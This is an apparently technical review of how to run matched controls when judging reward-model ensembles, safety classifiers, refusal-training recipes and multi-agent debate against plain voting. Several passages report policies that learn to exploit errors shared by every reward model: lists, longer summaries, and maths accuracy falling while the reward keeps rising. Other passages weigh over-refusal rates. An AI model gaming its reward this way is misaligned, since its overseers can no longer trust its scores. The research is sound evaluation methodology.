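The five reward models in that study all started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues asked whether an ensemble does better if its members also differ in pretraining. They pretrained a language model, T5, with five seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size.

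The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But in best-of-n selection, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

The researchers then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble on summaries of Reddit posts, using 3-billion-parameter reward models and the mean rule. They counted how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

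| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One model, on average | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds of one pretrained model | 87.3% |
| Five models with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The second row is an ensemble-matched control for the third:

90.0 − 85.3 = (90.0 − 87.3) + (87.3 − 85.3) = 2.7 + 2.0

More than half of the gain came from separate pretraining. But this comparison is between five pretraining runs and one, so the training compute is very unequal.

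A larger reward model trained on the same preference data graded these summaries, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data. For summaries, its grades also favored ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. For conversations with an assistant, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not significant. Single reward models were significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks.

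Eisenstein and colleagues note that WARM, a 2024 method that averages the weights of reward models, uses only models that share a pretraining run. Merging needs this shared starting point, so a lab that averages weights can't use the more diverse ensembles, whose members come from different pretraining runs. The control for a new reward-model recipe that averages weights is then an average of the same number of reward models, fine-tuned the ordinary way with different seeds.

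Other methods use less compute by sharing most of the network across the ensemble. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compares one reward model, three full reward models and one model with three scoring heads, with three reinforcement-learning seeds for each. The three heads reduced overoptimisation compared with the single reward model. However, heads on one network may share more errors than separate models do. *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges several experts into one reward model, cites a comparison in which ensembles of small trainable add-ons (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of heads.

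*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that ensembles are impractical because organisations typically train only one reward model per domain. It uses a single reward model to make best-of-n more cautious. This kind of method is a useful extra baseline because, if it does as well as a cautious ensemble, the lab doesn't need the additional reward models.

### Errors that all the reward models share

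Even the ensembles with separate pretraining failed when every member rewarded the same bad habit. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers did. The Reddit summaries doubled in length. On a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary is harder to get wrong.

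Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) averaged the judgements of one model each from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but accuracy on school mathematics improved early and then fell while the reward kept rising.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement can't reveal this kind of failure. Suppose the error of each of K judges is c + u, where c is an error that all the judges share and u is the judge's own independent error. Then

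error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/K

expected disagreement = (K − 1)/K × Var(u)

where disagreement is the variance of the judges' scores around their mean. The first line is the correlation formula in another form. The shared error doesn't appear in the second line, so a variance penalty is blind to it.

A lab needs a measure of quality from outside the ensemble to detect an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates lists by one point, their scores are the same as they would be if lists really were one point better.

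*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is more optimistic. It proves that gains from training on a reward model close to the true reward carry over to the true reward, and derives how fast averaging reward models brings them closer to it. This explains why ensembles reduce reward hacking, but by the formula above, the reward models' shared error limits how close averaging can bring them to the true reward.

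### Matching the strength of optimisation

Which reward model looks better depends on the amount of optimisation, because overoptimisation sets in gradually. One reward model may do better than another when the lab picks the best of 16 answers but worse when it picks the best of 1,000.

Researchers measure the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give to the optimised model's answers. For best-of-n, it is

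log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that an ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. An ordinary answer then has density 1 at every position u, and the best of n answers has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first is log n + (n − 1) log u. Log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers, which gives the formula. If some answers have equal scores or come up more than once, the true divergence can be smaller, so Eisenstein and colleagues treat the formula as an upper bound.

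| Answers generated (n) | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 12,500 | 8.43 |

The last row shows the largest setting that Coste and colleagues tried. The divergence grows slowly because each additional unit requires nearly three times as many answers.

With best-of-n, a lab can match the strength of optimisation by using the same n on both sides. With reinforcement learning, the same number of steps can move two models by different amounts, so the lab has to compare their quality at the same divergence. Eisenstein and colleagues train each model roughly to convergence under several penalties on divergence. They argue that a model measured partway through training may not yet have gained all the reward available at that divergence. Coste and colleagues calculate divergence differently for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, so the two values are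 not interchangeable.

A cautious ensemble might also help just by limiting how far training changes the language model, which a stronger KL penalty would do with only one reward model. Coste and colleagues ran this control with noisy rankings. With a single reward model, stopping overoptimisation took a penalty weight of 0.2, which significantly reduced performance. With the cautious ensembles, a weight of 0.01 was enough and caused no notable loss in performance. The ensembles were therefore better scorers, at least in this set-up.

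Choosing among more answers can cancel an ensemble's advantage. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a lab picks the answer with the highest combined score out of n, that score overstates the answer's quality by at most √(2v log n) on average, ignoring any constant offset for the prompt. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the combined score's error. By the correlation formula, averaging five reward models whose errors correlate at 0.5 reduces this variance to 60% of a single model's. The bound is then the same for five models with about 100 answers as for one model with 16. A lab that tests an ensemble at n = 16 and deploys it at n = 100 could lose all the protection it measured, although a bound on the error doesn't predict the actual loss.

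### Mixing safety data or merging safety models

To make a model both helpful and safe, a lab can mix safety examples into its general training data. It can also fine-tune a safety model and a helpful model from the same checkpoint, then merge their weights. Because the second method combines two trained models, its matching control is a merge of two models trained on the mixed data with different random seeds.

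Both approaches also have a setting that controls how often the model refuses. For mixing, it is the share of safety examples, and for merging, it is the weight given to the safety model. A lab that tries only one setting of each can mistake a stricter model for a better one.

| Model | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed training, 10% safety data | 88% | 4% |
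| Mixed training, 20% safety data | 93% | 7% |
| Safety model and helpful model, merged | 95% | 7% |
| Two seeds of mixed training with 20% safety data, merged | 94% | 7% |

Merging beats the first mixed model by seven points, but five of those points come from refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. At equal over-refusal, the lead is two points. Merging two ordinary models trained with different seeds gains one of those points, so training the safety model separately accounts for only the other.

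The merging studies in the previous section don't answer this question, because neither Khan and colleagues nor Laskar and colleagues merged several seeds of a jointly trained model. A safety team that merges several seeds of its mixed recipe would provide new evidence, and it needs no further training if it already has those seeds.

### Small ensembles of classifiers

Many safety systems also use a separate classifier to check requests or answers. Developers can combine several small classifiers with little compute, but they can easily misread the gain.

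The *Baszta* pair from the first section combines the main model with a variant that gives rare categories more weight in training. On the crime-heavy test, the pair's micro-F1 rose slightly, but its macro-F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.660. The table gives the scores on the four outside tests.

| Outside test (F1) | Main model | Variant | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck-PL | 0.644 | 0.613 | 0.645 |
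| KLEJ CBD | 0.671 | 0.687 | 0.671 |
| BAN-PL | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.667 |
| PolyGuard-PL | 0.562 | 0.511 | 0.517 |

The pair did no better than the main model on three of the tests and clearly worse on the fourth. It combines models from two recipes, one of which is usually weaker. A pair trained with the main recipe on two different seeds might do better, and comparing the two pairs would show whether the variant adds useful diversity or only lowers the average.

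Combining models gave better results in a related task. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, trained classifiers to find 19 human values, such as security and tradition, in single sentences. They tested whether it helps to use the eight broader categories into which psychologists group these values. In the structured system, a first model predicts the broad categories, and the system reports a specific value only if the first model predicts its category.

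This gate did not reliably improve performance. Ordinary classifiers without it were significantly better in four of the eight categories. Small ensembles scored higher than the best single classifier in seven of the eight, and the gain was significant in three. In one of those three, macro-F1 rose from 0.286 to 0.303.

The result is less surprising given that a gate can only remove flags. If the gate passes 90% of the true cases, the whole system can find at most 90% of them. The same limit applies to a safety system that sends only suspicious requests to a second, more careful model.

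Yeste and Rosso also show that a gate can seem to help when it does not. They tested an earlier gate that removes sentences in which it finds no values. For one pair of categories, macro-F1 on the validation data rose from 0.58 to 0.77 when they scored only the sentences that passed. On the full test set, the score was 0.58 with or without the gate. A lab that measures its second-stage safety model only on requests flagged by the first stage would make the same error.

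The ensembles' success is weak evidence about which training recipe is best. Yeste and Rosso used validation data to choose the members from a pool of classifiers with different inputs, each trained with one seed. Because they used only one seed, they advise caution about differences below one or two points, and the significant gains were only 1.2 to 2.1 points. A control with several seeds of the plain classifier would show whether the different inputs matter.

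Their claim about thresholds also needs a matched baseline. According to the abstract, tuning thresholds raised one score from 0.41 to 0.57. But the plain classifier reached only 0.43 with tuned thresholds. The classifiers that scored 0.57 also used extra information about the words in each sentence, so the 16-point gain reflects both the tuning and the extra information.

### A design for a refusal-training recipe

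Suppose a lab has a new recipe for training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and may deploy either one model or three. The lab can answer the main questions with eight training runs.

| Arm | Training runs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Three seeds of the old recipe, each alone | 3 | How well the old recipe works, and how much seeds vary |
| Three seeds of the new recipe, each alone | 3 | Whether the new recipe improves a single model |
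| The three old models combined | 0 | How much combining gains by itself |
| The three new models combined by the same rule | 0 | Whether the new recipe makes a better ensemble |
| The old recipe with more refusal examples | 1 | Whether the new recipe is just stricter |
| One old model sampled repeatedly | 0 | Whether the ensemble needs separately trained models |
| One larger model trained with the old recipe | 1 | Whether a larger model would be a better use of the compute |

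None of the safety studies above runs all of these arms. Coste, Eisenstein and their colleagues matched the number of reward models and tracked optimisation strength, but they measured general quality rather than refusals at an equal over-refusal rate. *Baszta* matched thresholds, but its ensembles combine different recipes.

The lab needs dangerous requests and harmless ones, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. It should split both kinds into a calibration set and a test set. A simple rule for combining the models is to refuse if at least a set number of them (one, two or three) refuse, and otherwise to give the answer of one model chosen in advance.

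These rules allow only three over-refusal rates, so the lab can rarely match two arms exactly. It can get a finer scale by sampling each of the three models ten times per request and using the share of refusals among the 30 answers as a score. For a fair comparison, a single model needs 30 samples per request. The lab uses the calibration set to choose a threshold for each arm at which that arm refuses, say, 5% of harmless requests. It then compares how often the arms refuse dangerous requests on the test set, where it should also check that their over-refusal rates are still about equal.

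Comparing models at the same rate of over-refusal can change the conclusion even without an ensemble. Suppose that at its usual settings the new model refuses 92% of dangerous requests and 9% of harmless ones, while the old model refuses 85% and 4%. If the old model refuses 91% of dangerous requests when its threshold is adjusted so that it also refuses 9% of harmless ones, the new recipe's lead is one point instead of seven.

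When a lab tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, it should search for attacks against each arm separately, with the same number of attempts for each. It should attack an ensemble as a whole. If the lab only reuses attacks developed against the old model, it won't test the new model against attacks designed for it.

The lab also has to decide who judges whether an answer is dangerous. A reward model used in training is a poor choice, because the language model may have learned to exploit its errors. Afrin and Shihab point out that if researchers measure several judges against one imperfect standard, noise in that standard looks like an error the judges share. They recommend using two standards whose errors are independent, preferably two different kinds of standard. For refusals, these could be human labels and a classifier from another developer.

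If the new recipe changes how the reward model learns, the lab should test that step first. *RGDT-Bench* (2026) is a good example of such a test. It compares three kinds of reward model with different inputs and supervision, training each kind three times with the same 9-billion-parameter base model, data splits, example weights, optimiser and number of passes. After a similar test, the refusal lab can train language models with the old and new reward models and compare them at the same KL divergence. If the new recipe uses three reward models and the old one uses one, the lab also needs an arm with three ordinary reward models.

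The easiest control to start with is the old model with a different threshold, since this takes no training. If it refuses as many dangerous requests as the new model at the same over-refusal rate, the lab has no evidence yet that the new recipe is safer, so it can postpone the larger runs.

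## Checking debate and model-combined answers against plain voting

In the ensembles described so far, members answer without seeing one another's answers. In multi-agent debate, several agents (usually copies of one language model) answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and then keep or revise their own answers. They normally vote after a fixed number of rounds.

The vote can raise scores by itself, as it did for the randomly perturbed models of RandOpt. The natural control therefore keeps the vote and removes the exchange. Three agents that answer in three rounds produce nine answers, so the control takes nine independent answers from the same model and returns the most common one. The gain over a single answer then splits as in the first section:

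debate − one answer = (debate − vote) + (vote − one answer)

Debate uses more compute than voting with the same number of answers, because debaters also have to read earlier answers. Suppose a question has 200 tokens and every answer has 300. Nine independent answers take 9 × (200 + 300) = 4,500 tokens. In the debate, each of the six later answers also requires reading the three answers from the previous round, which adds 6 × 900 = 5,400 tokens. A voting control with the same 9,900 tokens could have about 20 votes.

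### Five agents on seven tests

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) compared debates among five agents with a vote over the same agents' first answers. They tried three forms of debate: each agent reads all the other agents' answers, each reads only some of them, or a central agent merges the answers. Each form ran for two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy over seven tests, from arithmetic to medical questions.

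| Model | One answer | Vote of five | Best of the nine debates | Worst of the nine debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 65.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.9% | 56.7% |

For Llama, the split is

69.9 − 62.0 = (69.9 − 72.4) + (72.4 − 62.0) = −2.5 + 10.4

Voting alone produces the whole gain, and adding debate reduces it. The comparison favours debate, because the table reports the best of nine debate versions, chosen by test score. The best debates also used 15 answers, counting two rounds of revision, while the vote used five.

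Qwen's vote leads the best debate overall only because of arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. Over the other six tests, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. Llama's vote still leads by 2.3 points without arithmetic.

Choi and colleagues explain the weakness of debate with a simple model. An agent whose belief consists of six counts for the right answer and four for a wrong one answers correctly with probability 0.6. It then reads five answers and adds one count for each. If those answers are also right with probability 0.6, it adds an average of three right counts and two wrong ones, so its expected probability of answering correctly is 9/15, or still 0.6. Such a process is called a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its current value.

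However, debate also makes the agents' answers more alike, which weakens the final vote. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If debate brings all five to the same answer but each is still right 60% of the time, the vote is right only 60% of the time. Debate can therefore lower the group's score without lowering any agent's average accuracy.

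In the model, agents find right and wrong answers equally persuasive, so its result would not apply to a debate that favours right answers. Choi and colleagues tested this by using the answer key to lock in every right answer as soon as an agent gave it, and Qwen's average rose to about 83% after five rounds. Without the key, they tried favouring the previous round's majority answer, which raised a two-round debate's score to 76.3%, just below the plain vote.

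### Nine answers on each side

In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared a debate among three agents over three rounds with a plain vote over nine answers, so both methods used the same number of answers. They tested 23 models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters.

| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
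| MMLU (academic questions) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer on these tests. It tied with a vote over nine answers on the first two tests and scored 2.3 points lower on the third. Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total because the debaters also read each other's answers.

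The exchange gave the agents some information. They changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%, which is better than the martingale model predicts. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But using the same number of calls to generate nine independent answers worked equally well.

Ferreira and colleagues also let 80 teams of three different models debate. Mixing models can help without any discussion, so they compared debate with a vote of three answers from each team member, rather than nine answers from one model. The vote scored 89.4% and debate scored 88.4%. In 19 cases, a debating team beat its best member by at least ten points. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points for debate and 16.4 for the vote, so the gains came from the choice of models.

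Some debate transcripts in the study grew too long for the models' context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once), and the agents returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before the researchers enlarged the windows and by 0.06 points afterwards. A lab should count empty and cut-off answers for both methods before it concludes that either method produces better reasoning.

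### Revising without peers

Debaters also get to reconsider the question, which could help even if they learned nothing from one another. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) isolated the effect of peers by comparing two arms. In each arm, ten agents answered in three rounds, for 30 answers in total, and voted at the end. Agents in one arm saw their own previous answer and those of their nine peers, while agents in the other saw only their own.

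| Test | Model | One answer | Revising alone | Revising with peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 61.0% | 58.8% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 48.3% | 20.7% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 41.0% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 47.7% | 45.0% |

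Revising alone scored higher than revising with peers in all six comparisons, although the two Llama differences were too small to distinguish from zero. It also used less than half as many tokens. Revising with peers made the Qwen and Llama agents agree with each other more, which reduced how much voting could improve accuracy. On GSM-Hard, agreement among Qwen's agents was 83.5% with peers and 73.0% without. Their average accuracy was slightly higher with peers (56.1% against 54.0%), but the final vote added only 2.7 points instead of 7.0. Ministral's agents agreed with each other less when they revised with peers.

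Much of Ministral's 28-point gap on GSM-Hard could come from answers cut off by the token limit. Agents had only 350 tokens for each answer on that test. In an early trial on MMLU-Hard, the same limit made 82% of Ministral's answers invalid before the researchers raised it to 1,024.

Bertalanič and Fortuna added a third arm, in which agents read reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard in this arm, better than when it read its peers' work on the actual question. The study doesn't include a vote over 30 independent answers, which would show whether revising alone works better than plain voting. Revising may well work better for Ministral on GSM-Hard, since a vote over its ten first answers scored only 27.7%.

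### An equal ceiling is not equal use

Some researchers give each method the same token limit instead of the same number of answers. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed at most 960 generated tokens per question, whether the method was a single answer, a vote among three answers, or a debate between two agents with a moderator.

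| Test | Model | One answer | Vote of three | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue (questions that need several facts) | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| MuSiQue | Ministral-3-8B | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| GSM8K | Ministral-3-8B | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate won only the first comparison, where it used far more of its token allowance than voting did. On MuSiQue, the median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, and the median debate used between 422 and 518. On GSM8K, the token limit may have hurt debate, because each debater had to fit its first answer into 192 tokens while the single answer could use all 960. A report of such a test should give the number of tokens each side actually used, as Hu and colleagues do.

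They also tested whether a lab could reserve debate for the questions that need it. When Llama's three votes on a MuSiQue question all differed, debate corrected the voted answer 16 times and made it wrong twice. Debating only those questions scored 45.0%, against 43.7% for debating every question, but this gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The rule also misses 31 of the 47 questions on which debate corrected the vote, because at least two of the three votes had agreed on a wrong answer.

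### A lead for debate at ten calls

In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) report that debate outperformed voting when both used ten model calls. The task is to infer an unstated attribute of a product, such as its sleeve style, from a photograph and a title. With GPT-4o, they report 85.7% for a single answer, 86.7% for a vote of ten answers and 87.9% for a debate between two agents over five rounds. They did not match the number of tokens, and they acknowledge that debate needs more.

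The 87.9% equals the average of the best score in each of five product categories, not the score of a single five-round debate. The clothing score comes from five rounds, the home-goods score from three, and the other three from two. The five-round debate's category scores average 87.2%, although the paper lists 86.8%. That debate therefore leads voting by at most about half a point.

The shorter debate is better evidence. Two agents debating for two rounds scored 87.4% with only four calls, 0.7 points more than the vote of ten. This gap is about 12 of the 1,610 products, and two was one of several numbers of rounds tried on the same test. Five agents debating for two rounds used all ten calls and scored 86.2%, slightly less than voting. Debate may well help on this task, because agents can point out details in a picture that others missed, but the number of agents and rounds matters as much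 as the choice between debating and voting.

### Debating dangerous requests

Free-text answers are harder to vote on, so safety studies use other controls. In *RedDebate*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025) let three different models debate how to respond to dangerous requests. In the strongest version, another model, GPT-4o-mini, questions the debaters' reasoning. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, for Gemma-3-12B and two 8-billion-parameter models.

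| Method | Unsafe responses |
|---|---|
| One answer | 44.4% |
| Each model revises alone | 37.0% |
| Five answers, average | 42.7% |
| Five answers, safe if any one is safe | 29.7% |
| Debate with questions | 28.9% |
| Self-critique with written safety rules | 8.3% |
| Debate with questions and a memory of past feedback | 6.4% |

The two rows with five answers are Asad and colleagues' version of best-of-n. The average row doesn't combine the answers; it only measures a single answer's error rate more precisely. The other row assumes a perfect judge that finds a safe answer whenever there is one. Debate did slightly better than this limit and used fewer tokens per model, so extra sampling is unlikely to explain its gain. Some of the gain might come from the questioner, GPT-4o-mini, which is from outside the group of debating models. However, Asad and colleagues still found an improvement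 when they replaced it with a weaker open model.

Self-critique, in which each model revises its own answer according to rules written by people, is a harder baseline. On HarmBench, it produced far fewer unsafe responses than debate without memory. It also did better in a second group of three models, with 15.4% unsafe responses against 21.0% for debate. On CoSafe, a test built from conversations, debate did better in both groups (5.8% against 11.2%, and 4.5% against 8.1%).

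Debate beats self-critique on HarmBench only when the debaters also receive lessons from earlier debates. Asad and colleagues gave self-critique extra revisions until it used nearly as many tokens as debate, and report that it still did worse, presumably than debate with memory. Matching token use doesn't give self-critique those lessons, so a cleaner control would let the self-critiquing models retrieve them too. It would also compare all conditions at the same rate of refusing harmless requests.

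### When a model writes the final answer

A language model can also replace the vote by reading several candidate answers and writing the final one. It may do worse this way than alone, so Kim's decomposition uses four conditions. The table shows all four for the 100-question test from the first section.

| Condition | Candidates the final model reads | Accuracy compared with no candidates |
|---|---|---|
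| Direct | None | 0 |
| Single-slot | One, with the other slot marked as empty | −4.0 |
| Duplicate | One, repeated in both slots | −12.3 |
| Multi-candidate | Two, from different models | −3.0 |

The three baselines put the same system in a different light:

−3.0 = 9.3 − 12.3 = 1.0 − 4.0

The final model scored 9.3 points higher when it read two different candidate answers than when it read the same answer twice. But two different candidates beat a single candidate by only 1.0 point, and did 3.0 points worse than no candidates. The 9.3-point gap mostly reflects how badly the final model did with a repeated answer, so it isn't evidence that the lab should run a second model. To decide that, the lab needs the comparison with no candidates, and preferably also a comparison with a vote over several of the final model's own answers.

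Better candidates can reverse the result. In the later three-candidate test, on a set of questions called FRAMES, the final model scored 46.5% when given no candidates, 41.5% with the weaker ones, and 62.0% with the stronger ones. But one of the stronger models scored 61.5% by itself in a separate test with somewhat different settings. Most of the 15.5-point gain from the stronger candidates could therefore come from access to a better model, so the baselines should include the best candidate alone.

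The final model's score also depends on what it reads. Kim had each candidate answer written from a different set of documents. The final model scored 47.2% when it read only the answers and 65.6% when it read only the documents. It scored 65.7% when it read both, so the answers added almost nothing.

### Agents trained on debates

A lab can also fine-tune the agents on their debates. The control then needs the same number of agents with the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, because extra training can help even when the data contains no debates.

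Asad and colleagues tested one form of this, in which GPT-4o-mini explains what went wrong in debates that contain unsafe responses, and each debater trains on the explanations. The share of unsafe responses on HarmBench fell from 28.9% to 12.6%. The effect differed greatly between models. Qwen3-8B's share fell from 28.6% to 2.6%, while the distilled DeepSeek-R1 model's fell from 33.4% to 30.1%.

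Both figures come from three debating models with the same questioner, so the effect of combining models cannot explain the drop, but ordinary safety training might. The experiment lacks a control for this, in which GPT-4o-mini would explain the faults in answers that the models wrote without debating. Three models would then be fine-tuned on an equal number of these explanations and debate each other. If they improved as much as the models trained on lessons from debates, the lessons would not have to come from debates.

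A lab that trains on whole transcripts should also separate the effect of the training data from the effect of how the agents combine their answers. In the invented results below, three agents give nine answers in every cell.

| | Agents vote | Agents debate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on ordinary answers | 77 | 76 |
| Fine-tuned on debate transcripts | 77 | 79 |

Suppose the same agents scored 70 in a debate before any fine-tuning. The lab could announce a gain of nine points, but ordinary fine-tuning accounts for six of them. The transcripts add the other three when the agents debate and nothing when they vote, so the agents have become better at debating but not at answering alone. The gain over the best ordinary system, in which the agents vote, is two points, and debating takes more tokens than voting.

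The ordinary answers should cover the same questions as the debate transcripts and contain about as many training tokens. If the lab keeps only debates that end in a correct answer, it should filter the ordinary answers in the same way. When every agent is a copy of one fine-tuned model, the design needs only two training runs. When the agents train on different transcripts, for example one as a critic and two as solvers, the control needs three models trained with different seeds, because separately trained agents may make less similar mistakes.

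A lab that has already trained its debaters can start by having them answer independently and vote, which requires no further training. If voting scores as well as debate, the lab can drop the debate, and the models no longer need to read each other's answers. The lab then only has to test the effect of the training data.

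## Running the comparison and reading the result

A lab with the right control can still reach the wrong conclusion if it picks its ensemble after seeing the test scores, or if it underestimates how much those scores would change if it repeated the experiment. It can avoid most of these errors by doing the work in a fixed order.

### The order of the work

The lab first writes down its claim and the smallest gain that would change a decision. "The new recipe trains better single models" and "five new models beat five old ones" are different claims, so the lab tests them with different cells of the two-by-two design.

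The smallest gain determines how many test questions the lab needs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found a rule of thumb that holds on many tests. If two models with accuracy p answer the same N questions once each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(p(1 − p)/N)

Suppose the second invented lab, whose ensembles scored 66 and 68, cares about gains of two points or more. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.5 points, so the lab would usually miss a true two-point gain. It would need about 4,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting one. Votes vary less than single answers, so comparing ensembles may take somewhat fewer questions.

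Next, the lab trains a pool of models with each recipe, using different seeds. It should keep the bad runs unless it set in advance a rule for discarding them and applies that rule to both recipes.

The third step is to freeze the combining rule, including the members, their weights, the temperature and the treatment of ties. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, did this with nine language models of up to 3 billion parameters. They used the models' agreement on half of the questions to estimate how far to trust each one, then fixed the weights and tested the ensemble on the other half. They also chose the best single model on the first half, and in one comparison took a vote over eight of its answers to each mathematics problem, as many as each ensemble member gave. The voting reduced the ensemble's lead over that model from 2.0 points to 1.6.

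The score for the same nine models depends heavily on the rule used to combine their answers. A majority vote scored 63.0%, twelve points below the best single model. Averaging the models' answer distributions with equal weights scored 71.4%, and using the estimated weights instead raised this to 76.9%.

All arms then answer the same questions, so that none gets an easier test. Wang illustrates the benefit with models that solve about half of HumanEval, a programming test of 164 problems.

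| Comparison | Smallest difference that reaches significance |
|---|---|
| Different questions, one answer each | 11 points |
| Same questions, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same questions, several answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Averaging here means averaging the scores of several answers, which makes the measurement steadier without turning the answers into a vote.

Finally, the lab reports every cell of the design, including the ones that don't support its claim, along with the number of runs it trained and discarded.

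### Which member to compare with

Suppose five models score 55, 58, 60, 62 and 70, and their majority vote scores 66. The vote scores five points above the average member and four points below the best member.

The average member is the right reference for measuring the combining effect, because it estimates what the lab gets from training one model. The best member is the right one for deciding whether to run all five, since the lab already has that model and could run it alone. The two comparisons can lead to different conclusions. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026) describes majority voting as a consistent improvement over single models on medical questions, but its best single model scored 77.7%, while the votes ranged from 72.2% to 78.9% depending on which models took part.

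The lab should choose the best member using questions separate from the test set. If five equally good models have test scores that vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score will be 1.2 points too high on average. An ensemble that scores one point below this model may therefore be slightly better.

### How often a vote beats its best member

In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) tested 30 language models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, and formed all 31,900 possible groups of two, three or four. In every group, the best member missed at least one question that another member answered correctly. But a majority vote beat the best member in only 9.98% of groups of three. When Kim chose the best member using half of the questions and compared it with the vote on the other half, the share rose to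 18.71%.

The paper also reports 1.27% for all group sizes together, but this figure is less informative. Under Kim's rule, a group of two can't beat its better member because both have to be right, and a group of four is marked wrong on every two-two split. If the most common answer wins instead, 4.52% of the groups of four beat their best member.

These rates cover every possible group, including those that combine one strong model with two weak ones. Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds are much closer in accuracy, so their vote should beat the best member more often.

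Kim used only the 356 questions, out of 500, on which all 30 models gave a readable answer. The models averaged 79.1% on these and 65.9% on the rest, so excluding the rest made the test easier. The effect on the main result was small. When each group of three kept every question its own members had answered readably, the share of winning votes was 8.05%. In a comparison of two recipes, dropping each recipe's unreadable answers separately could favour the one that gives more unreadable answers to hard questions.

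The audit also tested whether diversity scores predict which groups gain from voting. For groups of three, the table gives rank correlations between diversity scores and the group's gain over its best member, before and after Kim controlled for the best member's accuracy and the members' average accuracy.

| Diversity score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one of two members is right | −0.667 | +0.292 |
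| At least one of two members is wrong | −0.650 | +0.339 |
| Focal diversity (high when members seldom fail together) | −0.537 | +0.049 |
| Both of two members are wrong | −0.449 | −0.432 |

Weaker groups disagree more, so the first column isn't reliable evidence that disagreement harms a vote. The accuracy of the best and average members accounts for 92% of the variation in the disagreement ranks. The positive values in the second column aren't reliable either. The value of 0.339 fell to 0.092 with a more flexible control for accuracy and to about zero in a smaller pool of 16 models. Only the last score stayed negative under every control for accuracy, which is expected because a vote can't easily correct mistakes that its members share.

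The scores are also linked by arithmetic. For two models,

average error rate = share both get wrong + ½ × share exactly one gets right

If both models are wrong on 15% of questions and exactly one is right on 25%, their average error rate is 15 + 12.5 = 27.5%. At a fixed average accuracy, more disagreement therefore always means fewer shared mistakes, so a paper can't count the two as separate evidence. Even the proportion of shared mistakes barely predicts success, since it ranks a winning group above a losing one only about 60% of the time. A lab that wants to know whether its new models combine better should combine them rather than rely on a diversity score.

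### Three references in a clinical safety test

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong options could lead to serious harm, so the test measures dangerous mistakes as well as accuracy. The study also tested four ensembles of three models each, which answered by majority vote.

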